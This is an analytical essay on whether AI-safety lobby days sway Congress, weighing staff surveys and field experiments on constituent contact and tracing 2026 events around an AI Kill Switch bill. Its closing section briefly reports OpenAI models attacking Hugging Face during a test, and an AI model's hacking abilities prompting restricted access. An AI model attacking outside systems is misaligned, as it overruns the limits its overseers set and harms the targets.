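A legislator doesn't learn from a visit how many people agree with the visitors. Three visitors could be the only people in the district who worry about AI, or the most determined of 50,000. Staff distrust emails, which should be a better measure of numbers, because they have become so easy to send. One office described in *How congressional offices process constituent communication* received 9,300 communications in 2001 and 123,000 in 2017. Another office answered a constituent's message, and the constituent replied that they had never written, apparently having forgotten signing a form email.

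Some constituents also give up more than others to visit. A retired man who lives an hour from Washington gives up much less than a nurse who flies in from Idaho. Organisers make visiting easier by booking the meetings, training the volunteers and giving them a weekend with people who share their fears, which some would enjoy for its own sake. A lobby day visit is therefore a weaker sign of concern than one a constituent arranges alone, though still a much stronger one than a form email. It helps if volunteers who took unpaid leave to come mention it.

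### What staff say about visits

Campaigners who share PauseAI's view that visitors have an outsized influence usually cite the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys of congressional staff. The foundation asks staffers how much various kinds of contact with the Washington office might influence their member if the member "has not already arrived at a firm decision on an issue". The 2010 results below come from the foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), and the 2015 results come from *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017).

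| Kind of contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" influence, 2010 | "A lot" or "some", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents' visits | 46% | 51% | 94% |
| Individual emails | 19% | 69% | 92% |
| Phone calls | 14% | 72% | 84% |
| A lobbyist's visit | 8% | 74% | 83% |
| Form emails | 1% | 50% | 56% |

In 2010, 260 staffers took the survey, and 194 senior managers and mail staff answered this question. In 2015, 233 took it and about 190 answered. Nobody seems to have published newer percentages. Fitch, then the foundation's president, wrote in *'Special interests' in Washington are closer to home than you might think* (Star Tribune, 2023) that visits still tied for first place with contact from someone who represents other constituents, which is encouraging for local coalitions like the one in Pittsburgh.

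Advocacy groups have overstated what these numbers show. RESULTS's *Keep at it. Your advocacy is working* (2017) told volunteers that researchers had talked with over 1,200 congressional staff, and that meetings "absolutely" have an impact. The figure came from 1,241 responses to thirteen surveys, 91 of them from citizen advocates rather than staff.

More importantly, the foundation asked staffers to predict what might influence their boss and never checked what did. Staffers may not know what changes a member's mind, and few would want to admit that their boss ignores voters. The question was also about undecided members, but on many votes the party's position determines how a member votes. Fitch and colleagues themselves say that many other factors affect the few high-profile decisions that could lose a politician an election.

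The answers are also too generous to be very useful. If 83% of staffers think a lobbyist's visit has at least some influence, and more than half think the same of form emails, "some" can't mean much. The share answering "a lot" is more informative. In slides for a World Wildlife Fund lobby day, the Congressional Management Foundation put that share at 54% for constituents' visits and 7% for lobbyists' visits, a slightly wider gap than in 2010. This is decent evidence that staff respect visits from constituents, or at least think they should.

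The foundation also has an interest in the result. It offers subscriptions and training to groups that lobby, and a professional society for people who run associations helped pay for the 2017 report. The foundation may well have reported the answers accurately, but it had little reason to look for evidence that visits don't work.

### How well staff know their voters

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) tested how well congressional staffers know their constituents' opinions. In August 2016 the researchers surveyed the most senior policy staff in every congressional office, and 101 people from 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6%. Over 80% said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. The researchers then asked them to guess what percentage of people in their district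 or state supported each of five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

Congressional staffers were poor at guessing public opinion in their own districts. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, but 91% of staffers underestimated it in their own. On limits to carbon dioxide, 78% guessed too low. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staffers with more experience in Congress guessed no better. Those who expected a close election weren't much better either. Staffers who expected their boss to win by only two percentage points were still off by about 43 points on background checks.

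Staffers tended to assume that voters agreed with them. On background checks for gun buyers, the errors of staffers who supported the policy differed by 36 percentage points from those of staffers who opposed it. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal groups also made worse guesses about voters' opinions. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had expected this because they thought groups with a mass membership would be closer to the public than groups representing companies.

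A simpler explanation is that most voters in nearly every district supported four of the five policies, as did liberal groups. A staffer who listened mainly to those groups would have guessed better even if their members were very different from the average voter. The researchers also counted the National Rifle Association, which has millions of members, among the conservative and corporate groups, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a group's politics from that of its type. So the study doesn't show that ordinary people's organisations generally make staff better informed. A visit gives staff a more accurate idea of what voters think only if the visitor's views are closer to local opinion than the staff's existing guess.

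Nobody seems to have run the same test on AI. Staff badly misjudged their voters' views on the five policies, even though the policies were prominent and Congress had recently considered bills on them. Staff probably know even less about what their voters think of superintelligence.

### Which constituents an office notices

For *The View from the Hill*, Miler (2007) interviewed House staff about health policy and found that they noticed only a small share of the local groups with a stake in it. A group's size didn't determine whether an office noticed it. Offices were more likely to notice people who contacted them and people who gave money.

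For a later book, Miler interviewed 80 staffers who covered health care or natural resources and compared their answers with census and employment data, according to the University of Illinois' *In picturing their districts, legislators see some and not others*. She also interviewed six representatives to check that they saw their districts the way their staff did. She argues that legislators overlook some constituents because busy people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, as most people do when a visitor asks them where to eat.

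This is probably the best evidence that visits raise attention, but it is a correlation, and an office that already cares about doctors may give them more reasons to get in touch. Miler could also look up how many people in a district worked in a given industry, but no census counts people who fear superintelligence. An office that never hears from them therefore has few other reminders that they exist.

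The interviews with 18 senior staffers mentioned earlier also support this. One legislative director said he could tell that an issue mattered to voters from the number of local groups working on it and from the constituents who flew in to lobby, which is much like what happens on a lobby day.

Staff also seek out opinions, a practice the interviewers call "provoked petitioning". When few voters have written about a pending bill, staff ask the companies, associations and officials it would affect for their views. They usually turn to people they already trust. On an AI bill, that could easily mean a technology company or the local chamber of commerce, unless somebody else has already got to know the office.

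Fitch and colleagues describe a food bank manager who used Twitter to ask her followers to contact their representative about cuts to food aid. A staffer phoned her to complain, but some months later, before another budget vote, the office contacted her first. This is one anecdote from an organisation that helped train her, but it shows that a constituent can become someone the office consults. Staff can see whom a food bank feeds, while a small group of constituents worried about AI will find it harder to convince a staffer that a bill affects them in particular.

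Most offices want to hear about local effects. According to the Congressional Management Foundation, 91% of staffers said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% often received that information. "My boss rarely acts if there isn't an impact on his district", one House legislative assistant told the foundation. This is awkward for anyone whose main fear is human extinction, which would affect every district equally. It is one more reason to open with a local issue, such as jobs.

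### Five visits in one district

Suppose five people in a district of about 760,000 visit their representative's office in one month to talk about AI risk. The office can learn quite a lot from them if nobody asked them to come, but they are useless as a sample of local opinion because they selected themselves.

A staffer in a district with 600,000 adults might be considering two possibilities. In a calm district, one adult in 1,000 is intensely worried about AI, or 600 people. In a worried district, one in 100 is, or 6,000 people. If each intensely worried person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of visiting the office in a given month, the staffer should expect 0.6 visits that month in the calm district and six in the worried one. Five visits in a month would then be about 450 times as likely in the worried district.

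Suppose she finds out that a national group arranged all five visits. The group needed only five willing people, and with some effort it could have found them among 600 about as easily as among 6,000. The visits are nearly as likely in the calm district as in the worried one, so she should hardly change her estimate. She still knows that five constituents cared enough to come, and that the group can find people in her district. She could learn more by asking how many people the organiser approached, or by waiting to see whether any of the five return on their own.

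The figure of 450 depends on invented numbers, and a real staffer has no idea what share of worried people visit. Five friends who encourage each other to come are much weaker evidence than five strangers. The staffer can reasonably conclude that the subject deserves an hour of her time, but not that a majority wants a ban on superintelligence, because even in the worried district 99% of adults aren't intensely worried.

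In a 2016 survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked staffers to imagine receiving 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. Staffers were much more likely to say they would tell the member about 20 letters than about two, but going from 20 to 200 made a smaller difference. If visits work the same way, the first few about AI matter most, and a group with 50 volunteers would do better to spread them across ten offices than to send them all to one.

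The researchers also varied who had written the letters. When the writers were simply constituents, 34% of staffers thought the letters at least somewhat representative of local opinion, compared with 29% when the writers were members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Over a third said the group members' letters were not representative at all, compared with around 10% for ordinary constituents. Each comparison group had only 17 to 36 staffers, so these figures are imprecise, but a volunteer should probably introduce herself as a constituent before she mentions PauseAI. She shouldn't hide the connection, because a staffer who discovers it later may feel deceived.

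Staffers trusted employees of a large local company far more, and 62% thought these employees' letters were at least somewhat representative. This is hard to justify, because a company can organise its workers just as a campaign organises its supporters, and workers may find it harder to refuse their employer.

### Whether lobby days distort representation

A lobby day may make staff even more wrong about who speaks for the district, because the people who contact Congress are already unusual. Neblo's *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025) reports that 22% of American adults in a survey of 1,001 said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo thinks the true figure is about one in seven, because people overstate their civic participation. People with degrees are more likely to get in touch, and over 47% of those who hadn't done so found it too difficult or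 time-consuming. An organisation that trains a few determined people and books their meetings gives them an even larger share of the office's attention, at the expense of people who can't take a weekday off.

Defenders of lobby days can reply that Congress wouldn't be any more representative if volunteers stayed home. Offices rarely poll their constituents, so without visitors they would still depend on their own assumptions and on groups with paid lobbyists. Offices can also misread silence. Over 40% of those who hadn't contacted their member believed that members don't care about their concerns, and Neblo argues that they are frustrated rather than content. One chief of staff interviewed about constituents' opinions said that people who attend public meetings inform their neighbours about politics, so "maybe they're more important than the other 719,000 people".

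The reply is a persuasive argument for hearing constituents, but a weaker one for giving strong feelings extra weight, at least on AI. Legislators often have good reason to listen most to the people who care most, because those people have the most to lose. A farmer knows and cares more about a farm bill than a dentist does. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, the dentist has as much to lose as the volunteer, who cares more mainly because she thinks that outcome is more likely. A staffer should treat her strong feelings as a reason to find out whether she is right, and for that he needs experts as well as constituents.

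Organisers can reduce the distortion by recruiting more widely. Humans in Control's interest in parents, students and rural areas makes sense both for this reason and as a way to reach more offices. Volunteers can also speak only for themselves, for example by saying "I'm one of your voters and this frightens me", unless they have a poll to support a broader claim such as "Your voters want a treaty".

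## Whether meetings change positions and votes

The fourth premise of the case for lobby days is that a volunteer's message, once it reaches the legislator, changes a public position or a vote. Political scientists have tested several versions of this by randomly choosing which state legislators receive a message. Calls and emails from constituents appear to have won votes for two state bills. But in the experiment most like a lobby day, a committed citizen briefed legislators face to face and had no detectable effect.

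### Briefings from advocates

That citizen was a disabled veteran who lobbied a southern state's legislature on veterans' issues. He had once interned for a state senator, led a group that raised money for veterans, and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) calls him a citizen advocate because he was not a highly paid professional, though he had better connections than most citizens.

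Their 2016 experiment covered 81 of the 99 members of the state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. Each bill had some drawback. One would have cut income tax for disabled veterans, at a cost to the state, and another, which encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off, was opposed by business groups. The researchers randomly assigned 24 legislators to meet with the veteran, 29 to meet with a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, and 28 to have no meeting. For each legislator assigned a meeting, they randomly chose four of the 16 bills to discuss. The veteran met with 22 of the 24 legislators and the staffer with 25 of the 29, and both gave the same information. The researchers then checked which legislators had cosponsored which bills.

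Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills assigned to the veteran and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer. The figure was 16.3% when the researchers assigned nobody to brief the legislators.

Most of the staffer's ten-point lead over no briefing arose because, by chance, he got more than his share of two bills that were popular anyway. If 60% of legislators would cosponsor one bill unprompted and only 10% would cosponsor another, a briefer who had no effect but covered the popular bill three times out of four would see 47.5% of his briefings followed by a cosponsorship, compared with 35% if he covered the two bills equally. Camp and colleagues removed this distortion by comparing legislators assigned a briefing on a bill with legislators not assigned one on the same bill.

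After this adjustment, the staffer's effect was 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points. The veteran's effect was −1.2 points, with a plausible range from about −5 to 3.

Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the advocate. This experiment alone doesn't establish that, because the gap between the two adjusted estimates could easily be due to chance. The result for the veteran is firmer and makes a large benefit unlikely, although he could still have raised cosponsorship by two or three points, which most campaigns would welcome.

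Like volunteers at a lobby day, the veteran visited offices in person and tried to build support for particular bills. But he was a constituent of at most one legislator on his list, and he brought technical information about the bills rather than news that voters cared about them. He also knew more than most legislators about life as a disabled veteran. A pharmacist who visits her senator's office about AI is a constituent with no special knowledge of the subject, and she mainly shows the office that a voter cares about it. The veteran's failure is therefore a warning to volunteers who plan to persuade with technical arguments, but it is weaker evidence about those who come mainly as worried voters.

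In the paper's other three experiments, set in a northern state with well-paid, year-round legislators, the lobbyists sent written material instead of meeting anyone. In May 2016, a private college's lobbyist asked 210 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, student aid and building grants. He also sent each of them a page of research on one item, chosen at random. Legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items he had sent research on and 2.9% of the others. He tried again with 206 legislators the following January, sending the page by post as well as email, and the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. Sending research on the same item in both years didn't help either. Legislators tweeted support in one of those 85 cases, compared with two of the 85 where he had never sent any.

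In March 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100. Nobody in either group tweeted about student aid, even though dozens of colleges met with legislators around the same time at an advocacy day organised by the association. This is only weak evidence against lobby days, because the colleges may have asked for something else and a legislator can support student aid without tweeting about it. In all three experiments, tweets were so rare that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

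The location of a meeting may also matter. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm that divided the 120-seat California legislature into three random groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices and another to meet in a restaurant, and didn't contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer to support a state policy and say so on social media.

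The researchers report in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* that support for the policy was more than 25 percentage points higher among those who met the lobbyist socially than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. The higher figure may cover only people who came to the restaurant, while the lower one may cover everyone the firm was supposed to invite. In both accounts, the researchers detected no effect from the office meetings.

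This is discouraging for volunteers, since a lobby day consists almost entirely of office meetings. However, the visitor in California was a professional asking for a social media post, and an office might treat its own voter differently. The result supports slower forms of contact, such as the hikes some Citizens' Climate Lobby volunteers take with Utah senator John Curtis. An AI safety volunteer who has already met her state representative's aide could suggest coffee next time. This is unlikely to convert an opponent, because the restaurant meetings worked least well on legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's.

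### The same facts from an insider

A year before the veteran's briefings, the caucus staffer had run a similar experiment alone in the same legislature. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports that 76 legislators took part. The staffer briefed all but two of them in person within three weeks, each on four bills randomly chosen from 16. He explained the problem each bill addressed, the current law and the likely cost, and left a printed summary. The caucus had endorsed none of the bills, and he told legislators so.

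Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 8.4. The journal version, Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), describes the same effect as a 60% increase. The percentage-point figure is more useful for estimating how many cosponsors a round of meetings might bring, because the 60% increase is from a low starting rate.

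The idea that insiders are more persuasive is more plausible with this evidence than with the 2016 results alone. The adjusted effect was about the same in both years, and the veteran's effect was about six points lower than the staffer's had been the year before. Chance would not often produce a gap that large. The comparison is imperfect because the bills and the session were different.

The staffer was also unusual. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had held the meetings himself while working for the caucus. Camp and colleagues describe their staffer as the same person, so the man who outperformed the veteran was apparently Zelizer, one of the paper's authors. He may have done better simply because he was very good at explaining bills.

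Legislators also had few sources of information about these bills besides him. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. An AI safety volunteer in Washington can't assume the same, because technology companies also brief congressional offices.

The briefings didn't always help a bill. One bill had a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and the staffer told legislators about the problem. The sponsor later fixed the error, and 93% of the legislators not assigned a briefing on the bill voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those assigned one. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards. Still, the result is a good reason for campaigners to get a bill's faults fixed before a lobby day, because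 legislators who hear about a fault may not notice that it was later corrected.

Volunteers can't become caucus staff, but they can brief the people who advise the member. A legislative assistant who writes a memo on an AI bill is, roughly as Zelizer was, an insider the member has reason to trust. If a volunteer persuades her, the member may find the argument more convincing from her than from the volunteer. But none of these experiments tracked a message from volunteer to staffer to member, and the California lobbyist's office meetings, some of them with staffers, had no effect.

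One persuaded legislator may also persuade others. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, describes two field experiments in which legislators' positions appeared to spread to their colleagues. If that is common, the other experiments underestimate the effects of a successful message, because legislators who heard it also raise support among colleagues who didn't, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. This is encouraging for a small organisation, which can visit a few well-chosen members and hope that others follow, but only if the visits persuade someone.

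### Messages from constituents

According to Camp and colleagues, an experiment by Yan (2020) found some evidence that phone calls from constituents made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill. It found no such effect for calls from the group's employee.

The clearest test of constituents' calls took place in Michigan in 2011, where a coalition wanted a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned the legislators' constituents and told them about Matt Epling, a Michigan teenager who killed himself after older students assaulted him. The firm then offered to connect them to their legislator for free. Those who agreed were to give their name and urge support for the bill.

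In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015), legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage. If the same effect held for every member of a 100-seat chamber, the bill would gain about 12 votes, enough to decide many close votes. Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. Bergan also found no reliable sign that the effect depended on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. One of ten such tests suggested that the calls affected Republicans differently, but one stray result among that many tests is unsurprising.

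These callers made very little effort. A stranger rang them, told them a sad story and put them through. If legislators respond to effort, 22 such calls should have counted for less than one visit from a constituent who took a day off work. The offices probably didn't know that the calls had been arranged. Twenty-two people phoning within a fortnight about a bill that hardly anyone mentions would look like a local groundswell. Volunteers at a lobby day can't rely on giving that impression, because they all arrive on the same day with an organisation's leaflets.

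An earlier experiment on emails involved 120 of New Hampshire's more than 400 state legislators. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) reports that a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces used software to direct its supporters' emails only to a randomly chosen group of the 120. Bergan, who ran the experiment, estimates in MSUToday's *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. The average legislator in the targeted group received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that recommends messaging legislators about AI safety and other causes.

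New Hampshire's districts are so small that three people make up as large a share of one as about 670 do of a US House district, which may help explain how three emails could change so many votes. Still, 20 points is probably an overestimate. Studies of this size can easily miss a modest effect, so the ones that report a clear result tend to be those in which luck pushed the estimate up.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the New Hampshire and Michigan results to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The estimates are a useful warning that a few hundred emails won't decide much in Washington, but they assume each message adds the same amount of support. In Michigan, calls to a legislator beyond the first 22 seem to have added nothing. A campaign with 650 willing callers would therefore have done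 better to spread them over 29 legislators than to direct 65 at each of ten. The post describes the evidence as weak.

Smith, a former Missouri state senator, also found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that contact from constituents seemed to substantially affect whether bills passed, while campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect. The analysis wasn't an experiment, however, and voters may phone most about the bills that legislators already want to pass.

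### Telling legislators what their voters think

Calls and visits show that some constituents care about an issue, but they are a poor guide to what the whole district thinks. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the state legislature in 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

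The size of the effect is less certain. A reanalysis by Alexander Coppock allowed for legislators passing the results on to colleagues and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. Coppock (2016) later corrected that reanalysis in *Information Spillovers*, so the higher figure can't be relied on.

This experiment is the least like a lobby day because no constituent met with a legislator, but it most directly tests whether legislators would act differently if they knew what voters wanted. Congressional staff make large errors about opinion in their own districts. A volunteer could correct such an error by bringing a good local poll on AI, but not by sharing only her own opinion.

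Polls can also work against a campaign, however, because the New Mexico legislators moved towards whatever their districts thought. A group that wanted to use this method on AI would have to commission a fair survey and accept that some districts might prefer faster development. Surveying enough people in each district would also be expensive. A national poll is cheaper, but a staffer can reply that her district is different.

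The table puts the experiments side by side. Effects are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Messenger | Channel | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate | Office briefing | Cosponsorship | −1.2, could be zero |
| Veterans' bills, southern state, 2016 | Caucus staffer | Office briefing | Cosponsorship | +4.0, could be zero |
| Veterans' bills, same state, a year earlier | Caucus staffer | Briefing in person | Cosponsorship | +5.0 |
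| College funding, northern state, 2016–18 | College lobbyists | Email, sometimes post | Supportive tweets | −1.4, −0.9 and 0, all could be zero |
| State policy, California | Professional lobbyist | Restaurant meeting | Public support | +12 or more than +25, depending on the account |
| State policy, California | Professional lobbyist | Office meeting | Public support | No detectable effect |
| Yan's experiment, state legislators | Interest group's employee | Phone call | Support for the group's bill | No detectable effect |
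| Yan's experiment, state legislators | Constituents | Phone call | Support for the group's bill | Some evidence of an increase |
| Smoke-free workplaces, New Hampshire | Constituents | Email | Votes | About +20 |
| Anti-bullying bill, Michigan, 2011 | Constituents | Phone call | Final vote | About +12 |
| Spending proposals, New Mexico, 2008 | Researchers | District poll results | Votes | Much closer to district opinion |

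### When legislators move

Adding up the larger numbers in the table would be a mistake because of what statisticians call the piranha problem, which Camp and colleagues mention. Party leaders, lobbyists, the press, voters' phone calls and many other things are supposed to influence legislators, but they can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same vote. The big effects must depend on circumstances, because a legislator who became 12 points more likely to support every bill that 22 people phoned about would soon support almost everything.

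Contact from constituents is probably most likely to change votes when few people are paying attention to the issue. Bergan points out that anti-bullying laws got little press coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on them. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but most legislators probably heard little about it from voters before the calls began. Bergan expects smaller effects on famous and polarised issues, which is a sensible guess, but none of these experiments tested it by comparing an obscure bill with a well-known one.

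A bill's low profile isn't enough to make lobbying effective. Nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the veterans' bills in 2016, yet the citizen advocate made no visible difference.

Meetings probably also work better when the legislator is inclined to agree but hasn't yet acted. In Zelizer's dissertation, the briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely supported other bills by the same sponsor. They roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, among legislators with an average record of supporting that sponsor. The restaurant meetings in California followed a similar pattern. For AI volunteers, this suggests visiting offices whose members have already expressed some concern about AI and asking them to sign something, instead of spending the day on committed opponents. It also means that visits work partly by getting legislators to state publicly an opinion they already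 hold.

The advantage of constituents over lobbyists fits the idea that legislators respond to news about their voters. An office already hears from experts and has reason to be wary of their motives, but it may learn something new from a constituent's call. That favours a simple message. If a volunteer has only a few minutes, her own reasons for worrying are probably more useful than a summary of how AI systems learn.

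Legislators don't take all voters equally seriously, however. MSUToday describes research by Butler and Dynes in which state and local policymakers rated an imaginary constituent as less knowledgeable when the constituent disagreed with them. Bergan and two colleagues then gave local policymakers emails about the minimum wage. The policymakers were more likely to think that a writer understood the issue if the writer summarised and cited a relevant study, and this helped more than claiming to have read a lot. Citing a study didn't make the writer seem less sincere.

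Evidence is still useful in the meeting, mainly with a sceptical office. A volunteer could open with her own fears and hand over one good study if the staffer doubts them. Better ratings for an imaginary letter writer don't show that a vote would change, but the advice takes almost no effort to follow.

Even in favourable conditions, a legislator's own views usually matter most. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 recorded votes on 33 laws in ten states with opinion in the legislators' districts. The votes matched majority opinion 66% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. Legislators' ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinions did. Legislators facing competitive elections did not reliably vote more in line with their constituents' opinions.

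This counts against PauseAI's argument that members of Congress listen to constituents because they want to be re-elected. If that were the main reason, the members most at risk of losing their seats should follow voters most closely. Matsusaka's results fit better with the view that voters influence policy chiefly by electing people who already agree with them. But his figures describe general patterns, and they don't rule out a campaign changing some votes on a subject where a member's ideology doesn't clearly determine their position. AI safety may still be such a subject, since both Hawley and Sanders want much tougher rules.

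Volunteers may also be asking for help too late. In all four of Camp and colleagues' experiments, lobbyists promoted proposals that others had already drafted. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, studied lobbying records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying did not seem to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, and it predicted outcomes best when lobbyists opposed a bill. The researchers didn't assign lobbying at random, so organisations may simply have been good at picking bills that would advance. If the relationship is causal, asking for a hearing or a committee vote could be more useful than gaining another cosponsor, at least when the visitor's own member has some say over the committee's schedule.

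### From state bills to Congress

None of these experiments randomly assigned constituents to visit a legislator's office. Kalla and Broockman randomised only how the organiser described the visitors. The effect of a constituent's visit to Congress about AI therefore has to be inferred from studies that each differ from it in several ways.

The Michigan study is the best guide to how legislators respond to voters, because real constituents made the calls and the outcome was a real vote. A visit should make a stronger impression than a call, and it gives the volunteer time to answer questions. But a congressional office hears from far more people than a state legislator does. An office that gets more than 2,000 messages a week, as one did in 2017, would barely notice 22 calls. Far fewer people come to the office in person, which is a reason to prefer visits in Washington.

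AI volunteers' requests are also much harder to grant. Michigan's bill required schools to write a policy, while AI volunteers want Congress to restrict some of the richest companies in the world or the president to negotiate a treaty with China. A legislator who supports either will face well-funded opponents, and her party may eventually tell her how to vote. The experiments are most encouraging for requests that resemble the state bills, such as cosponsoring a modest measure that few legislators have thought about. They offer very little encouragement to volunteers seeking a ban on superintelligence, particularly now that senators and company executives argue about one in public.

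Campaigners can still use these numbers to set expectations. Suppose volunteers visited the 14 Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee who had not cosponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act by June 2026, and each visit raised the chance that the senator would cosponsor by four percentage points, roughly the effect the caucus staffer had. The volunteers could expect about half a new cosponsor on average. If the senators decided independently and none would have signed without a visit, the chance that none signed would be 56%. With an effect of 12 points, as in the Michigan calls, that chance would be about 17%.

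The lack of new signatures after PauseCon is therefore to be expected whether the visits did nothing or worked about as well as a good briefing from an insider. To win several cosponsors at those rates, volunteers would need to visit dozens of offices whose members could sign the bill, and the Senate has only 100.

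## Separating a lobby day's effect from other causes

When a member of Congress cosponsors a bill after a lobby visit, the timing is weak evidence that the visit caused it, because volunteers tend to choose friendly offices, other groups lobby the same members, and news about AI reaches everyone in Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, for example, cosponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act three weeks before PauseCon. If she had signed three weeks after it, campaigners could easily have called her the lobby day's main success, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

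A lobby day can look effective just because volunteers chose offices that were already likely to support their bill. Suppose they visit 40 House offices that already worry about AI, 20% of which would cosponsor the bill unprompted, and skip the other 395, 2% of which would. The visited offices will then cosponsor at ten times the rate of the others, even if the visits do nothing.

Comparing each office with its own record before the visit helps, but it doesn't fully separate the visit's effect from other causes. If an AI system breaks into a company's network, for example, a sympathetic office will probably react more strongly than a hostile one, and the gap between them will widen even if volunteers visited neither.

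### A crowded year

On 16 April 2026, three days after PauseCon's main day of meetings, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Volunteers had been giving congressional offices much the same warning that week.

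The volunteers probably didn't cause the roundtable. The panel included company executives and academics, whom the subcommittee had presumably invited before the volunteers arrived. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was also on the panel. Many members were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had led the company to restrict access to it. Members also brought up many subjects that PauseCon had not, such as pornographic deepfakes and federal workers' use of chatbots. A volunteer may still have prompted Crane's question, but there is no public list of the offices that volunteers visited, so outsiders can't check whether they went to his.

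By September there were far more possible causes. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter warning that AI was developing faster than people's ability to control it, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. That call to action is part of a separate campaign to get people to phone Congress, which is another possible cause. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers.

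In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reports that people with knowledge of the talks over a Senate safety bill attributed it largely to Coxon's resignation. Those sources were anonymous and may have been guessing at the senators' motives, but they were much closer to the negotiations than any volunteer was. A campaigner could plausibly argue that PauseCon's volunteers, who included Texans, had made the Texas senator Ted Cruz, one of the lawmakers then working on the bill, more receptive. OpenAI was also lobbying, and on 9 September it emailed a number of congressional offices to urge them to pass AI safety legislation.

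That Saturday, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk agreed. Congress still did not expect to act soon. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Democratic senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". If Warner is right, events determine when Congress acts, and visits can only affect how ready an office is when such a moment comes.

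### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

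The bill's timing is a misleading guide to its origin. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, and their announcement mentions the attack. But a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face had reported the attack about a week before OpenAI did, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, so the draft existed at around the time the news first came out, and work on it had probably begun earlier. The attack probably helped Lieu win support for a bill he was already writing. The bill might not even have covered the attack, which began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

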